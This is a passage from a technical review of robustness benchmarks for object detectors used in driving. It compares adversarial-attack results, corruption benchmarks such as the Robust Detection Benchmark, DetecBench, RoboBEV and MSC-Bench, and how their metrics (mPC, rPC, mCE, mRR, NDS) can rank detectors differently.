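| Mislabel, least likely class | 16.44% | 69.68% |

The untargeted attack removes almost the entire score of one YOLOv3 implementation but only about a fifth of the other's, so a study that named only the model could report either result. The create version leaves the highest mAP on TOG's own implementation. This fits with phantom detections having little effect on AP, although the attack could also have been less effective.

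The second attack, AFOG, targets transformer-based detectors. It resizes each picture before altering it, and DETR's mAP on the altered pictures was 13.23%, compared with its usual 80.3%. When the team returned the altered pictures to their original size, its mAP rose to 66.56%. Whether the attack works in a car may therefore depend on where the attacker can intervene. A change made after the software resizes the frame would keep its effect, but a change to the original camera image might lose most of it.

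Winter and colleagues excluded AFOG because they wanted attacks that still work when conditions change. That is reasonable for a benchmark on transfer, but it removed an attack that can target transformer-based detectors directly. In results that Jayasundara and colleagues cite, AFOG lowers DINO's score from 56.8 to 7.3. Their own attack follows AFOG's experimental set-up, so it may also weaken after resizing. Their result shows that small changes to an image can make DINO fail almost completely, but not that those changes would still work after a car processes the image.

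Details such as image size and software can also explain a low transfer score, so attacking the tested detector directly is more informative. A high transfer score is easier to interpret because it shows that an attacker doesn't need access to the tested detector.

### Averages over attacks and tests of defences

Nguyen and colleagues suggest summarising a detector's results across several attacks by its mean or worst performance. YOLOX's mAP falls by an average of 36% over the eight attack versions in the main results, but by 84% under the strongest. DINO's falls by 12% on average and by 40% at most. Adding weak attacks to a benchmark would improve the mean without making any detector safer, but it could not improve the worst result.

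Defences also need testing against several attacks. Winter and colleagues retrained YOLOv3 on images altered by one attack and tested it on others. In the table, EBAD's strength setting is 50, and both attacks come from YOLOv3.

| Training images | mAP, no attack | mAP, EBAD | mAP, OSFD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered VOC images | 75.8% | 28.1% | 8.3% |
| EBAD | 68.7% | 66.0% | 49.4% |
| OSFD | 73.5% | 53.5% | 69.1% |
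| 75% OSFD, 25% EBAD | 73.0% | 64.8% | 68.9% |

Training on EBAD looks like the best defence in a test against EBAD but leaves the detector much weaker against OSFD. Training on the mixture of attacks protects almost as well against each attack as training on that attack alone, and it lowers mAP on unaltered images by less than 3 points.

Retraining on ordinary VOC images also helped. Under EBAD at a strength setting of 10, it raised YOLOv3's mAP from 22.0% to 48.7%, while the score without an attack stayed at 75.8%. The team attributes this to the detector becoming familiar with VOC images, which differ from the COCO images it was first trained on. The original benchmark may therefore exaggerate how vulnerable a detector is to mislabelling on the kind of images it was trained for. A fair test of a defence needs this control, because otherwise gains from familiar images would be attributed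 to adversarial training.

### Equal ε is not equal strength

Attack papers usually state the permitted size of the change as a number called ε (epsilon), but they define it differently. In EBAD, ε limits the L∞ norm, which is the largest change to any colour value in the finished image, on a scale from 0 to 255. In CAA, ε limits each step of the attack rather than the total, so a setting of 10 produces an average L∞ of 43.5. In Phantom Sponges, ε limits the L2 norm, the square root of the sum of all squared changes.

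| Attack | ε | L∞ | LPIPS | mAP of YOLOv3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EBAD | 10 | 10.0 | 0.11 | 22.0% |
| EBAD | 30 | 30.0 | 0.40 | 19.3% |
| EBAD | 50 | 50.0 | 0.62 | 18.1% |
| CAA | 10 | 43.5 | 0.13 | 12.3% |
| CAA | 30 | 56.1 | 0.31 | 6.0% |
| OSFD | 5 | 7.0 | 0.20 | 6.6% |
| Phantom Sponges | 70 | 90.0 | 0.23 | 63.7% |

L∞ is a poor guide to how altered an image looks, because it measures only the largest change to any single value. A 500 by 375 pixel picture has 562,500 colour values. Changing every value by 10 gives an L∞ of 10, while changing only one value by 50 gives an L∞ of 50, although nobody would notice that change. The L2 norm orders the two changes more sensibly, at 7,500 and 50, but it doesn't account for how the changes are arranged in the picture.

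LPIPS (Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity) more closely reflects how different two images look to people. It passes the original and altered images through a neural network trained to classify pictures and measures how far apart the network's internal responses are. Identical images score 0, and a higher score means a more visible difference. OSFD makes the smallest change in the benchmark by L∞, but its LPIPS is almost twice that of EBAD at ε = 10.

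Winter and colleagues could hardly see the changes when the average LPIPS was below 0.2, and noticed flaws above 0.3. They stress that they based these limits on looking at examples, not on a study with viewers. LPIPS also varies between images attacked with the same setting. For CAA at ε = 30, the mean is 0.31 with a standard deviation of 0.13, so the changes can be inconspicuous in some images while others are clearly damaged.

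Comparing attacks at a similar LPIPS can change which one appears stronger. At ε = 30, EBAD distorts the picture more than CAA but lowers mAP less. At an LPIPS of about 0.12, CAA still lowers mAP more than EBAD. Raising EBAD's setting from 10 to 50 increases its LPIPS more than fivefold but lowers YOLOv3's mAP by only 4 points, so a stronger setting mostly makes the attack easier to see.

Visibility matters less in a self-driving car, where nobody may be looking at the camera images. An attacker who can alter them doesn't have to keep LPIPS low unless software checks for distortion. A more useful control here would be random noise with the same L∞ limit as the attack, as in the test that left DINO at 56.2. The benchmark's main results have no such control, so they don't show how much of the fall in mAP at the strongest settings comes from ordinary damage to the image.

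## Noise, blur and weather: the Robust Detection Benchmark

Fog, grain and blur affect a car's camera images far more often than adversarial patches do. In 2019, Michaelis and colleagues built the Robust Detection Benchmark to measure how much accuracy a detector loses when images are corrupted in these ways. They adapted it from ImageNet-C, a test for image classifiers by Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich. The benchmark introduced two scores for detectors, mean performance under corruption (mPC) and relative performance under corruption (rPC), which can rank detectors' robustness differently.

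### Fifteen corruptions at five severities

A program applies each of the benchmark's 15 corruptions to every test image at five severities, which gives 75 corrupted copies of the test set with the same ground-truth boxes. Developers can use four more corruptions to tune a detector before the test.

| Group | Test corruptions | For tuning only |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian, shot, impulse | speckle |
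| Blur | defocus, frosted glass, motion, zoom | Gaussian |
| Weather | snow, frost, fog, brightness | spatter |
| Digital | contrast, elastic transform, pixelation, JPEG compression | saturation |

Gaussian noise resembles the grain of a warm sensor in poor light, and shot noise comes from the random arrival of photons. Impulse noise changes only scattered pixels. The program simulates frost by laying pictures of frost over the image. The 15 test corruptions do not include rain or darkness, although both are common on the road.

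Developers may not train on any of the 15 corruptions, because the benchmark tests how well a detector works on kinds of image damage that were not in its training data. Earlier research on image classifiers had found that training on one kind of distortion gave little protection against others. A detector trained on the test corruptions could therefore score well and still fail in other conditions, such as a sandstorm.

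### From 75 scores to two

Let P(c, s) be the detector's score on corruption c at severity s, and P(clean) its score on the undamaged images:

mPC = (1 / 15) × Σ_c [(1 / 5) × Σ_s P(c, s)]

rPC = mPC / P(clean)

rPC is thus the robustness ratio from the first section, with mPC as the score on degraded input. The benchmark ranks detectors by mPC, not by rPC, but developers have to submit both, together with the clean score.

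mPC gives every corruption and severity the same weight, so it does not estimate how a detector would perform over a year of driving, when a car might meet fog every week but never frosted glass. Good results on JPEG compression can also make up for a near-total failure in fog. Some other benchmarks divide a detector's error by that of a fixed baseline model, which gives the mean corruption error (mCE).

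### Why the results on three datasets are not comparable

Michaelis and colleagues applied the corruptions to PASCAL VOC, COCO and Cityscapes, a dataset of street scenes from German and neighbouring cities. These are the results for Faster R-CNN with a ResNet-50 backbone, trained separately for each dataset:

| Dataset | Score used | Clean | mPC | rPC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PASCAL VOC | AP at an IoU of 0.5 | 80.5 | 48.6 | 60.4% |
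| COCO | COCO average | 36.3 | 18.2 | 50.2% |
| Cityscapes | COCO average | 36.4 | 12.2 | 33.4% |

Badly fitting boxes affect the scores in the first two rows differently, so the rows don't show that the detector is more robust on PASCAL VOC than on COCO. Suppose the three correct boxes in the scene of four cars have an IoU of 0.87 on the clean image. They count as correct at the eight IoU thresholds from 0.50 to 0.85, so the COCO average is 8 × 0.6875 / 10 = 0.55. If blur then lowers their IoU to 0.67, the average falls to 0.275, as in the first section. The ratio of the blurred score to the clean score is 50% by the COCO average but 100% by AP at an IoU of 0.5, although the detector and the blur are the same.

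COCO and Cityscapes use the same metric, and the clean results are almost equal, so the gap between 50.2% on COCO and 33.4% on Cityscapes reflects a real difference. Michaelis and colleagues link it to the many small objects in Cityscapes. A pedestrian 20 pixels high has so little detail that blur or noise can easily hide it. The two detectors were also trained on different images, so object size may not be the only cause. The Cityscapes figure is the lowest of the three and the most relevant to driving.

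### A better ratio for a worse detector

Michaelis and colleagues also tested a way to make detectors more robust. A program redraws each training photograph with the texture of a randomly chosen painting, which discourages the detector from relying on surface texture. They trained Faster R-CNN on ordinary images, on these "stylised" images alone, and on both together. On COCO, the results were:

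| Training images | Clean | mPC | rPC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 36.3 | 18.2 | 50.2% |
| Stylised | 21.5 | 14.1 | 65.6% |
| Both | 34.6 | 20.4 | 58.9% |

The detector trained only on stylised images has the best rPC but the worst scores on both clean and corrupted images. Its rPC is high because its clean score fell by 41% while its mPC fell by 23%. A detector with an AP of 1% on every image, clean or corrupted, would be useless in a car but would have a perfect rPC of 100%.

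mPC ranks the three correctly for anyone who has to choose one of them, with the mixed training first. Stylised training alone is not always a bad bargain under corruption, though. It raised mPC slightly on PASCAL VOC (from 48.6 to 50.0) and more clearly on Cityscapes (from 12.2 to 14.7), at the cost of 12.5 and 7.9 points on clean images. Mixed training did better on both datasets, with an mPC of 56.2 and 17.2 and almost no loss on clean images.

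### The same loss, a higher ratio

The ratio is rPC = 1 − loss / P(clean), where the loss is the clean score, P(clean), minus mPC. It can also rise when a detector loses as many points as before, because the same loss is a smaller fraction of a higher clean score. The next table shows this for detectors tested on COCO.

| Detector | Backbone | Clean | mPC | Loss | rPC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | ResNet-50 | 36.3 | 18.2 | 18.1 | 50.2% |
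| Faster R-CNN | ResNet-101 | 38.5 | 20.9 | 17.6 | 54.2% |
| Faster R-CNN | ResNeXt-101, smaller | 40.1 | 22.3 | 17.8 | 55.5% |
| Faster R-CNN | ResNeXt-101, larger | 41.3 | 23.4 | 17.9 | 56.6% |
| Cascade R-CNN | ResNet-50 | 40.4 | 20.1 | 20.3 | 49.7% |
| Hybrid Task Cascade | ResNeXt-101, larger | 50.6 | 32.7 | 17.9 | 64.7% |

Replacing Faster R-CNN's smallest backbone with its largest raises rPC by more than 6 percentage points, but the detector still loses about 18 points under corruption. Even Hybrid Task Cascade, the strongest detector of its time, loses 17.9 points. Its rPC of 64.7% is the highest almost entirely because its clean score is high. Michaelis and colleagues found that, except for blur, the loss from each type of corruption stayed roughly the same across backbones.

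A larger backbone doesn't reduce the number of points a detector loses under corruption, but it clearly reduces the share of the clean score that is lost, because the clean score is higher. A higher clean score doesn't always come with a smaller share lost, since Cascade R-CNN loses the same share as Faster R-CNN on the same backbone.

Comparing detectors with similar clean scores avoids this choice. Cascade R-CNN with ResNet-50 scores 40.4 on clean images and 20.1 under corruption, while Faster R-CNN with the smaller version of ResNeXt-101 scores 40.1 and 22.3. Cascade R-CNN improves the part of the network that turns visual features into boxes, while ResNeXt-101 improves the features themselves. The larger backbone therefore seems to help, by about 2 points in this comparison. Michaelis and colleagues similarly conclude that a better final stage can't recover information that the backbone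 has already lost.

He, Ding and colleagues (2023), in *On the Robustness of Object Detection Models on Aerial Images*, argue for measuring robustness by rPC rather than mPC, because a detector with a higher mPC may still lose performance faster than a weaker one. This is consistent if robustness means stability, but the stylised detector on COCO shows that a more stable detector can be less useful. Their mPC also covers 19 corruptions, including the four that the 2019 benchmark reserves for tuning, so it would differ from the original mPC even for the same detector and images.

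### Real rain, snow and night

A low score on simulated snow matters for driving only if it predicts how the detector will do in real snow. Michaelis and colleagues tested this on BDD100K, a set of 100,000 driving videos labelled by weather and time of day. They trained Faster R-CNN on clear-weather images and tested it on 725 images each of clear, rainy and snowy conditions. For the night test, they trained it on daytime images. Each cell gives the COCO average, followed by its ratio to the clear-weather or daytime score.

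| Test images | Ordinary training | Stylised | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 27.8 | 20.9 | 27.7 |
| Rainy | 27.6 (99.3%) | 21.0 (100.5%) | 28.0 (101.1%) |
| Snowy | 23.6 (84.9%) | 18.7 (89.5%) | 24.2 (87.4%) |
| Day | 30.0 | 24.0 | 30.0 |
| Night | 21.5 (71.7%) | 16.8 (70.0%) | 22.5 (75.0%) |

Michaelis and colleagues warn that many of the "rainy" images show only wet roads, so the ratio of 99.3% is weak evidence that detectors can cope with a downpour. Becker, Hübner and Arens (2026) ran into the same problem in *Self-Aware Object Detection via Degradation Manifolds*. For their tests on BDD100K, they checked the rainy images by hand and kept only those with clear signs such as rain streaks, poor visibility or water on the windscreen.

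Two of the ratios for rain exceed 100%, which points to a problem with the comparison in BDD100K. Its clear and rainy images show different streets with different traffic, so the ratio mixes the effect of the weather with how hard the scenes are. The corrupted datasets avoid this because their clean and damaged images show the same scenes. The problem with stylised training also recurs for snow, where stylised training has the best ratio (89.5%) but scores about 5 points below the other two.

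Michaelis and colleagues infer that synthetic and natural conditions are connected because training on both kinds of image, which raises mPC, also improves every result in rain, snow and darkness. Mixed training raised mPC by 12% on COCO and 41% on Cityscapes, but it raised scores on BDD100K by only 1% in rain, 3% in snow and 5% at night. Differences of 0.4 or 0.6 points on 725 images could be due to chance. The comparison covers three versions of one detector, so it can't show whether the benchmark would correctly rank a wider range of detectors for real weather.

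### Fog at three densities

BDD100K had only 13 foggy images in its validation set, too few for a test, so the team used Foggy Cityscapes, which adds simulated fog to the Cityscapes images. An attenuation coefficient β sets the fog's density. At a β of 0.005 per metre, about 61% of the light from an object 100 metres away reaches the camera directly, and at 0.02 about 14% does.

| Fog density β | Ordinary training | Stylised | Both |
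|---|---|---|---|
| No fog | 36.4 | 28.5 | 36.3 |
| 0.005 | 30.2 (83.0%) | 26.2 (91.9%) | 32.2 (88.7%) |
| 0.01 | 25.1 (69.0%) | 24.7 (86.7%) | 29.9 (82.4%) |
| 0.02 | 18.7 (51.4%) | 22.5 (78.9%) | 26.2 (72.2%) |

In the densest fog, the ordinary detector loses almost half its score, while mixed training keeps the score at 72.2%. Mixed training helps much more here than on BDD100K. But the fog is synthetic, and fog is one of the benchmark's 15 corruptions, so the result is weaker evidence about real weather than it first appears.

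The table also shows that an average over severities can hide how detectors compare at each one. On the 15 corruptions applied to Cityscapes, stylised training alone has a higher mPC than ordinary training (14.7 against 12.2). In fog, however, it does better only at the highest density, and in the lightest fog it is 4 points worse. A carmaker whose cars mostly drive in light fog would therefore pick the worse of the two detectors if it chose by mPC.

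### Large changes that do little harm

The size of the change to an image is a poor predictor of the damage to detection. Michaelis and colleagues measured the change each corruption made to PASCAL VOC images as the root mean square error (RMSE), the square root of the average squared change in pixel values. RMSE had a weak positive correlation of 0.45 with rPC, which means the corruptions that changed the pixels more tended to do slightly less harm.

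Brightening every pixel value by 50 gives an RMSE of 50 but leaves the outlines of cars and people largely intact. Impulse noise that changes only 3% of the values, each by 150, gives a lower RMSE of about 26, but the scattered specks break up the edges and textures that a detector relies on. Michaelis and colleagues cite fog and brightness as large changes that preserve local structure, and impulse noise as a small change with a drastic effect.

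They also tried structural similarity (SSIM), which compares local patterns in two images. Its correlation with rPC was 0.48, this time in the expected direction, with more similar images giving better results. With only 15 corruptions, correlations of this size could arise by chance. Each measure explains less than a quarter of the variation in rPC, so matching two corruptions by RMSE or SSIM would not make them equally hard.

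A learned measure may do better. Becker and colleagues added to a detector a small network that scores how far an image departs from clean ones, and tested it on 24 other kinds of distortion at five severities each. YOLOv10 tended to lose more mAP on distortions that the network distinguished more reliably from clean images, with a rank correlation of 0.85. Part of this correlation arises because raising a distortion's severity usually makes it both easier to recognise and more harmful. The linear correlation was only 0.41, so the measure is better at ranking distortions by harm than at predicting the size of the loss.

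### The worst corruption instead of the average

The detectors in the 2019 tests are now old. *SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* (2025) reports newer results for 61 detectors, including DINO and other transformer-based models. Its detection benchmark, DetecBench, applies the 15 original corruptions to COCO and adds ten "3D" ones, all at severity 3. The 3D corruptions use the scene's depth, so they can simulate fog or camera motion more realistically than a filter that treats the image as flat.

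The main score in DetecBench is the lowest mAP that a detector reaches on any corruption:

GAM₃ = min over c of P(c, 3)

GAM stands for Generalization Ability Measure, and the subscript 3 is the corruption severity. Suppose one detector scores 25 on 14 corruptions and 0 in fog, while another scores 20 on all 15. The first has the higher mean, 23.3 against 20, but its GAM₃ is 0. The second is safer for a car that may drive through fog.

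All the detectors had a very low GAM₃. They did reasonably well on most corruptions, though well below their clean scores, but failed almost completely on 3D fog and two kinds of 3D motion blur. Scores near zero for every detector show a serious shared weakness but are little help in deciding which detector is best. GAM₃ also depends more than mPC on the choice of corruptions, because one very hard corruption can bring every detector's score close to zero.

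Detectors that scored higher on clean images generally had a higher GAM₃. The backbone again made a large difference. DINO did relatively well with a large Swin transformer backbone but very poorly with ResNet-50. This fits the 2019 finding that robustness depends mainly on how well the backbone encodes the image. The number of parameters had only a moderate effect. DetecBench found no link between robustness to corruptions and robustness to white-box attacks, but the GAM₃ values were too low to settle the question.

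Average performance on the 3D corruptions correlated strongly with average performance on the 2D ones. *SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* therefore suggests that most future studies could skip the 3D tests, which take much longer to compute. Skipping them is reasonable for ranking detectors in general but would be a mistake for driving, because the detectors failed on fog and on blur from a moving camera.

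The same work claims that synthetic corruptions are a reliable proxy for real conditions, but its evidence comes from semantic segmentation, which assigns a class to every pixel. Across segmentation models trained on Cityscapes, the mean score on the 15 corruptions correlated very strongly with the score on ACDC, a dataset of real street images taken in fog, rain and snow and at night. The correlation was weak for simulated fog alone. Better models probably score higher on almost any images, which would produce some correlation even if the corruptions looked nothing like real weather. DetecBench contains no real bad-weather images.

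### Newer YOLO models and RT-DETR

Becker and colleagues tested YOLOv9, YOLOv10, YOLOv11 and the transformer-based RT-DETR on corrupted COCO images. The mAP of all four fell steadily as corruption severity rose from 1 to 5, and the curves had a similar shape. These newer detectors therefore still have the problem that the 2019 benchmark identified.

These curves don't show mPC values, because each image received only one kind of corruption, the same one at all five severities. This takes five test runs instead of 75, but it means calculating AP from a single ranking of the predictions for all the corruptions. A high-confidence false box in a brightened image can then rank above a low-confidence correct box in a foggy one and lower the score. Calculating AP separately for each corruption prevents this.

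The study also gives a reason to doubt that simulated weather closely resembles real weather. The added network had been trained on synthetic distortions other than weather. When given pairs of COCO images, one clean and one with simulated fog, it gave the foggy image a higher degradation score in about 99% of pairs, even at the lowest severity. Guessing would give 50%. For real photographs from another dataset, the figure was 77% for dense fog and 69% for heavy snow. Training the network on simulated weather as well raised these to 82% and 72%, so the simulations share some features with the real conditions. Part of the gap may come from differences between the datasets, and the test measures how recognisable the damage is, not how many cars a detector misses because of it.

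Becker and colleagues included every prediction with a confidence above 0.001 in the mAP curves, so the curves may not show a general drop in confidence like the one in the foggy scene of four cars. Their results for other detectors suggest that strong corruption causes such a drop. The scores of the three most confident detections distinguished a clean image from a corrupted one in up to 78% of pairs at severity 5, compared with about 53% at severity 1.

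## 3D detectors for driving: scores relative to a baseline and to clean data

The detectors in the 2019 benchmark draw rectangles on an image, but driving also requires knowing how far away objects are. 3D detectors place boxes in the space around the car, using cameras, LiDAR (a scanner that measures distances with laser pulses) or both. Some benchmarks compare a detector's score on corrupted data with its own score on clean data, while others compare it with a fixed baseline detector's score. The two comparisons can rank the same detectors in opposite orders.

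### What the nuScenes Detection Score adds to mAP

Many tests of 3D detectors use nuScenes, a dataset of 1,000 driving scenes from Boston and Singapore, each 20 seconds long. Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues (*nuScenes*, 2019) recorded it with six cameras, one LiDAR and five radars. A predicted box matches an object of the same class if the distance between their centres on the ground is within a limit. The benchmark calculates AP with limits of 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 metres, then averages over the four limits and ten classes to get mAP. Caesar and colleagues preferred distance to IoU partly because pedestrians and bicycles take up so little ground that a small position error can leave no overlap.

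The nuScenes Detection Score (NDS) combines mAP with five average errors, for position, size, orientation, velocity and attributes such as whether a person is sitting or standing. The formula, as *Open-vocabulary 3D object detection with promptable segmentation* (2026) gives it, is:

NDS = (1 / 10) × [5 × mAP + Σ (1 − min(1, error))]

The sum runs over the five errors. Each contributes at most 0.1, and an error of 1 or more contributes nothing. For example, BEVFusion, a detector that combines cameras and LiDAR, has an mAP of 0.685, which contributes 0.343. Its five errors lie between 0.19 and 0.30 and together contribute 0.371, so its NDS is 0.714.

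The benchmark calculates the errors only for objects that the detector found, using the 2-metre limit. A detector that misses most objects but measures the rest precisely can therefore keep almost half of the possible NDS.

### From ImageNet-C to RoboBEV

*Benchmarking and Improving Bird's Eye View Perception Robustness in Autonomous Driving* (Xie, Kong and colleagues, 2024) describes RoboBEV, a benchmark for detectors that convert camera images into a map of the surroundings seen from above. RoboBEV applies eight corruptions at three severities to the nuScenes validation images to produce nuScenes-C, a dataset of 866,736 images. Six of the corruptions are brightness, darkness, fog, snow, motion blur and colour quantisation, which reduces the number of colour levels. The other two are "Camera Crash", which removes the images from two, four or five of the six cameras, and "Frame Lost", which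 drops images at random.

RoboBEV has two summary scores. The mean resilience rate (mRR) is the rPC of Michaelis and colleagues calculated from NDS:

mRR = mean NDS under corruption / NDS on clean images

The mean corruption error (mCE) comes from ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich introduced in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (2019). To allow for differences in difficulty (fog usually obscures an object more than a change in brightness does), they divided a classifier's error rate on each corruption by that of AlexNet, an early deep network from 2012. ResNet-50, a later network, has an mCE of 76.7%, so its error rates average 76.7% of AlexNet's.

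A detector has no comparable error rate, so RoboBEV treats 1 − NDS as the error and uses the detector DETR3D as the baseline. For corruption c at severity s:

CE_c = Σ_s [1 − NDS(c, s)] / Σ_s [1 − NDS_DETR3D(c, s)]

mCE = (1 / 8) × Σ_c CE_c

DETR3D is the baseline, so its mCE is 100%. A lower mCE is better. The table gives mCE and mRR for seven of the detectors. The corrupted NDS is the clean NDS multiplied by mRR.

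| Detector | Clean NDS | Corrupted NDS | mCE | mRR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOLOFusion, full version | 0.538 | 0.347 | 92.9% | 64.5% |
| PolarFormer, ResNet version | 0.460 | 0.326 | 96.1% | 70.9% |
| BEVFormer, base version | 0.517 | 0.313 | 98.0% | 60.4% |
| DETR3D | 0.422 | 0.299 | 100.0% | 70.8% |
| Sparse4D | 0.544 | 0.299 | 100.0% | 55.0% |
| BEVerse, smaller version | 0.467 | 0.227 | 110.7% | 48.6% |
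| BEVDet, tiny version | 0.404 | 0.187 | 116.5% | 46.3% |

SOLOFusion, which combines images from a long stretch of the recent past, has the best mCE in the benchmark. A version that uses only a short history has a much worse mCE of 108.7%. The detector with the highest mRR (76.9%) has a clean NDS of only 0.262. Its mCE is 114.4%, so it performs clearly worse than DETR3D under corruption.

Sparse4D and DETR3D have the same average NDS on corrupted images, to three decimals, and almost the same mCE. Sparse4D is much better on clean images, but this lowers its mRR to 55.0%, against 70.8% for DETR3D. A carmaker that chose DETR3D for its higher mRR would lose accuracy on clean images without improving average accuracy on corrupted ones.

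Xie and colleagues found that mCE improves roughly in line with clean NDS, while mRR often doesn't. They suggest some detectors may be overfitted to nuScenes. Sparse4D fits this explanation, because its advantage of 0.12 over DETR3D on clean images disappears under corruption.

### How the ratio and the corruption error can disagree

Suppose detector A scores 0.60 on clean data and 0.42 under corruption, while detector B scores 0.42 and 0.336. The baseline scores 0.35 under corruption.

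| Measure | A | B | Better detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratio to clean score (mRR) | 0.42 / 0.60 = 0.70 | 0.336 / 0.42 = 0.80 | B |
| Error relative to baseline (RoboBEV's mCE) | 0.58 / 0.65 = 0.89 | 0.664 / 0.65 = 1.02 | A |

B has the better ratio but is worse in both conditions, like the detector trained only on stylised images in the COCO test. The ratio is more useful for judging how far to trust a clear-weather result in other conditions.

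Hendrycks and Dietterich had already seen this conflict among classifiers, so they proposed a second measure, Relative mCE. It subtracts each network's clean error from its error on corrupted images, then divides the classifier's result by AlexNet's. From AlexNet to ResNet, mCE improved considerably, but Relative mCE did not. The newer networks made fewer errors on corrupted images mainly because they made fewer errors on all images.

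Similar names add to the confusion. Song, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness-Aware 3D Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, review a separate benchmark with 27 corruptions of camera and LiDAR data. Its datasets include KITTI-C, based on recordings from Karlsruhe, and another nuScenes-C, which is different from RoboBEV's. The benchmark reports a relative corruption error (RCE):

RCE = (clean AP − corrupted AP) / clean AP

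RCE is 1 minus the robustness ratio, so A has an RCE of 0.30 and B has an RCE of 0.20. On nuScenes-C, the benchmark calculates RCE from both mAP and NDS. Song and colleagues warn against comparing the average corrupted scores of camera and LiDAR detectors, because the benchmark tests them on different sets of corruptions. *Towards robust multimodal 3D object detection via visual foundation models*, a 2026 study, still uses both datasets but reports AP for cars on KITTI-C and mAP on nuScenes-C.

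*Common Corruption Robustness of Point Cloud Detectors* (2022) presents a LiDAR detector benchmark that also has a score called mCE. Song and colleagues describe this score as the clean accuracy minus the corrupted accuracy, averaged over 25 corruptions, with no baseline detector. In the example, this difference is 0.18 for A and 0.084 for B. Lower is better for both this mCE and RoboBEV's, but B scores better than A on this one and worse on RoboBEV's.

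*On the Robustness of 3D Object Detectors* (Albreiki, 2022) adapts the ImageNet-C formula to indoor scenes by replacing the error with mAP. If mAP goes into the formula unchanged, a higher mCE indicates a better detector, so readers need the formula as well as the metric's name to interpret a score.

### Why snow counts for less than brightness

Snow does the most harm in RoboBEV. For each corruption, the table lists the average share of clean NDS that 22 detectors keep, DETR3D's error, and the corruption error of a detector whose NDS falls to zero.

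| Corruption | NDS kept, average | DETR3D's error | Corruption error at NDS 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 79% | 0.60 | 167% |
| Fog | 77% | 0.61 | 164% |
| Colour quantisation | 69% | 0.68 | 147% |
| Camera Crash | 66% | 0.71 | 140% |
| Motion blur | 59% | 0.73 | 136% |
| Frame Lost | 57% | 0.74 | 135% |
| Darkness | 45% | 0.72 | 139% |
| Snow | 35% | 0.81 | 124% |

Snow and darkness lower scores more for detectors that first estimate the depth of every pixel. The ten of 22 detectors that do this keep an average of 22% of their NDS in snow and 34% in darkness, compared with 46% and 54% for the others. Xie and colleagues link the largest drops to errors in these depth estimates. Most of the ten also use smaller images, which may contribute to the gap.

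mCE divides each error by DETR3D's error on the same corruption, so corruptions that DETR3D handles well count for more, as the last column shows. Raising the error by 0.1 under brightness raises mCE 1.35 times as much as the same increase in snow. mRR weights all corruptions equally because it divides every corrupted score by the same clean score.

This weighting can reverse a ranking. Suppose detector C scores 0.50 under brightness and 0.10 in snow, while detector D scores 0.38 and 0.23. D has the slightly higher average, 0.305 against 0.30. But with DETR3D's errors from the table as the baseline, the mCE over these two corruptions is 97% for C and 99% for D. C therefore ranks first, although a carmaker selling in a snowy country would probably want D.

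Hendrycks and Dietterich's remark that any baseline will do, even one that is always wrong, holds for a single corruption, where changing the baseline multiplies all the results by the same factor. In an average over several corruptions, changing the baseline also changes how much each corruption counts. A baseline that was always wrong would have the same error on every corruption and so give a plain average. *CEB Improves Model Robustness* (2020), a study of image classifiers, reports the plain average next to mCE, so readers can see whether the weighting changes the order of the models.

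### Losing a camera or the LiDAR

Xie and colleagues tested how well BEVFusion and TransFusion, which combine camera and LiDAR data, perform when one sensor fails. To simulate a camera failure, they set every pixel to zero. Removing all LiDAR points reduced the NDS to zero, so they simulated a LiDAR failure by keeping only the points in the quarter circle ahead of the car. The table gives the scores for BEVFusion and, in brackets, each score as a share of the score on clean data.

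| Input | mAP | NDS |
|---|---|---|
| Cameras and LiDAR | 0.685 | 0.714 |
| LiDAR only | 0.625 (91%) | 0.680 (95%) |
| Cameras and a quarter of the LiDAR view | 0.079 (12%) | 0.334 (47%) |

Without most of the LiDAR data, BEVFusion keeps 47% of its NDS but only 12% of its mAP, and TransFusion keeps 50% of its NDS but only 5% of its mAP. BEVFusion's five error terms still contribute 0.294 to its NDS because they cover only the few objects it finds. Judged by NDS alone, both detectors seem to have lost about half their ability, but they have almost stopped finding objects.

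The same effect probably inflates the results for Camera Crash. On average, that corruption removes 61% of the cameras, yet the 22 detectors keep 66% of their NDS.

Training BEVFusion on both cameras and LiDAR seems to make it rely heavily on LiDAR, even though the cameras still provide useful information when the LiDAR fails. A version trained on cameras alone reaches an mAP of 0.356, more than four times the combined detector's score when most of the LiDAR data is missing. Bad camera images can also worsen detection when the LiDAR works perfectly. In simulated darkness, the combined detector has an NDS of 0.679, slightly below the 0.693 of a version trained on LiDAR alone.

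### MSC-Bench and its two resilience scores

Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *MSC-Bench*, extend this kind of test to 16 corruptions that affect the cameras, the LiDAR or both. They tested six detectors that combine the two sensors. Their mean resilience score (mRS) is calculated in the same way as mRR. The mean relative resilience score (mRRS) compares a detector with BEVFusion:

RRS_c = Σ_s NDS(c, s) / Σ_s NDS_BEVFusion(c, s) − 1

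mRRS is the average over the 16 corruptions. The last column of the table shows how much higher each detector's plain average NDS under corruption is than BEVFusion's.

| Detector | Clean NDS | mRS | mRRS | Gain in average NDS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CMT | 72.9 | 67.2% | +32.9% | +25% |
| IS-Fusion | 74.0 | 62.1% | +22.4% | +17% |
| SparseFusion | 73.2 | 60.1% | +17.0% | +12% |
| TransFusion | 70.8 | 60.1% | +12.3% | +9% |
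| DeepInteraction | 69.1 | 59.0% | +6.9% | +4% |
| BEVFusion | 71.4 | 54.9% | 0% | 0% |

CMT ranks first on both resilience scores and is the only detector that beats BEVFusion on every corruption. SparseFusion and TransFusion have the same mRS, but SparseFusion has the higher mRRS because it also scores higher on clean data. IS-Fusion ranks second on both resilience scores, although Liu and colleagues describe its robustness as below expectations.

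mRRS is higher than the plain gain for all five challengers. It divides by the baseline's score, so the corruptions that BEVFusion handles badly count for more, which is the opposite of the weighting in mCE. Suppose BEVFusion scores 0.60 under a mild corruption and 0.10 under a severe one, while another detector scores 0.60 and 0.20. The other detector has an mRRS of +50%. With BEVFusion as the baseline, its mCE is 94%, which looks like an improvement of only 6%. DeepInteraction even has a positive mRRS although it does worse than BEVFusion on eight of the 16 corruptions.

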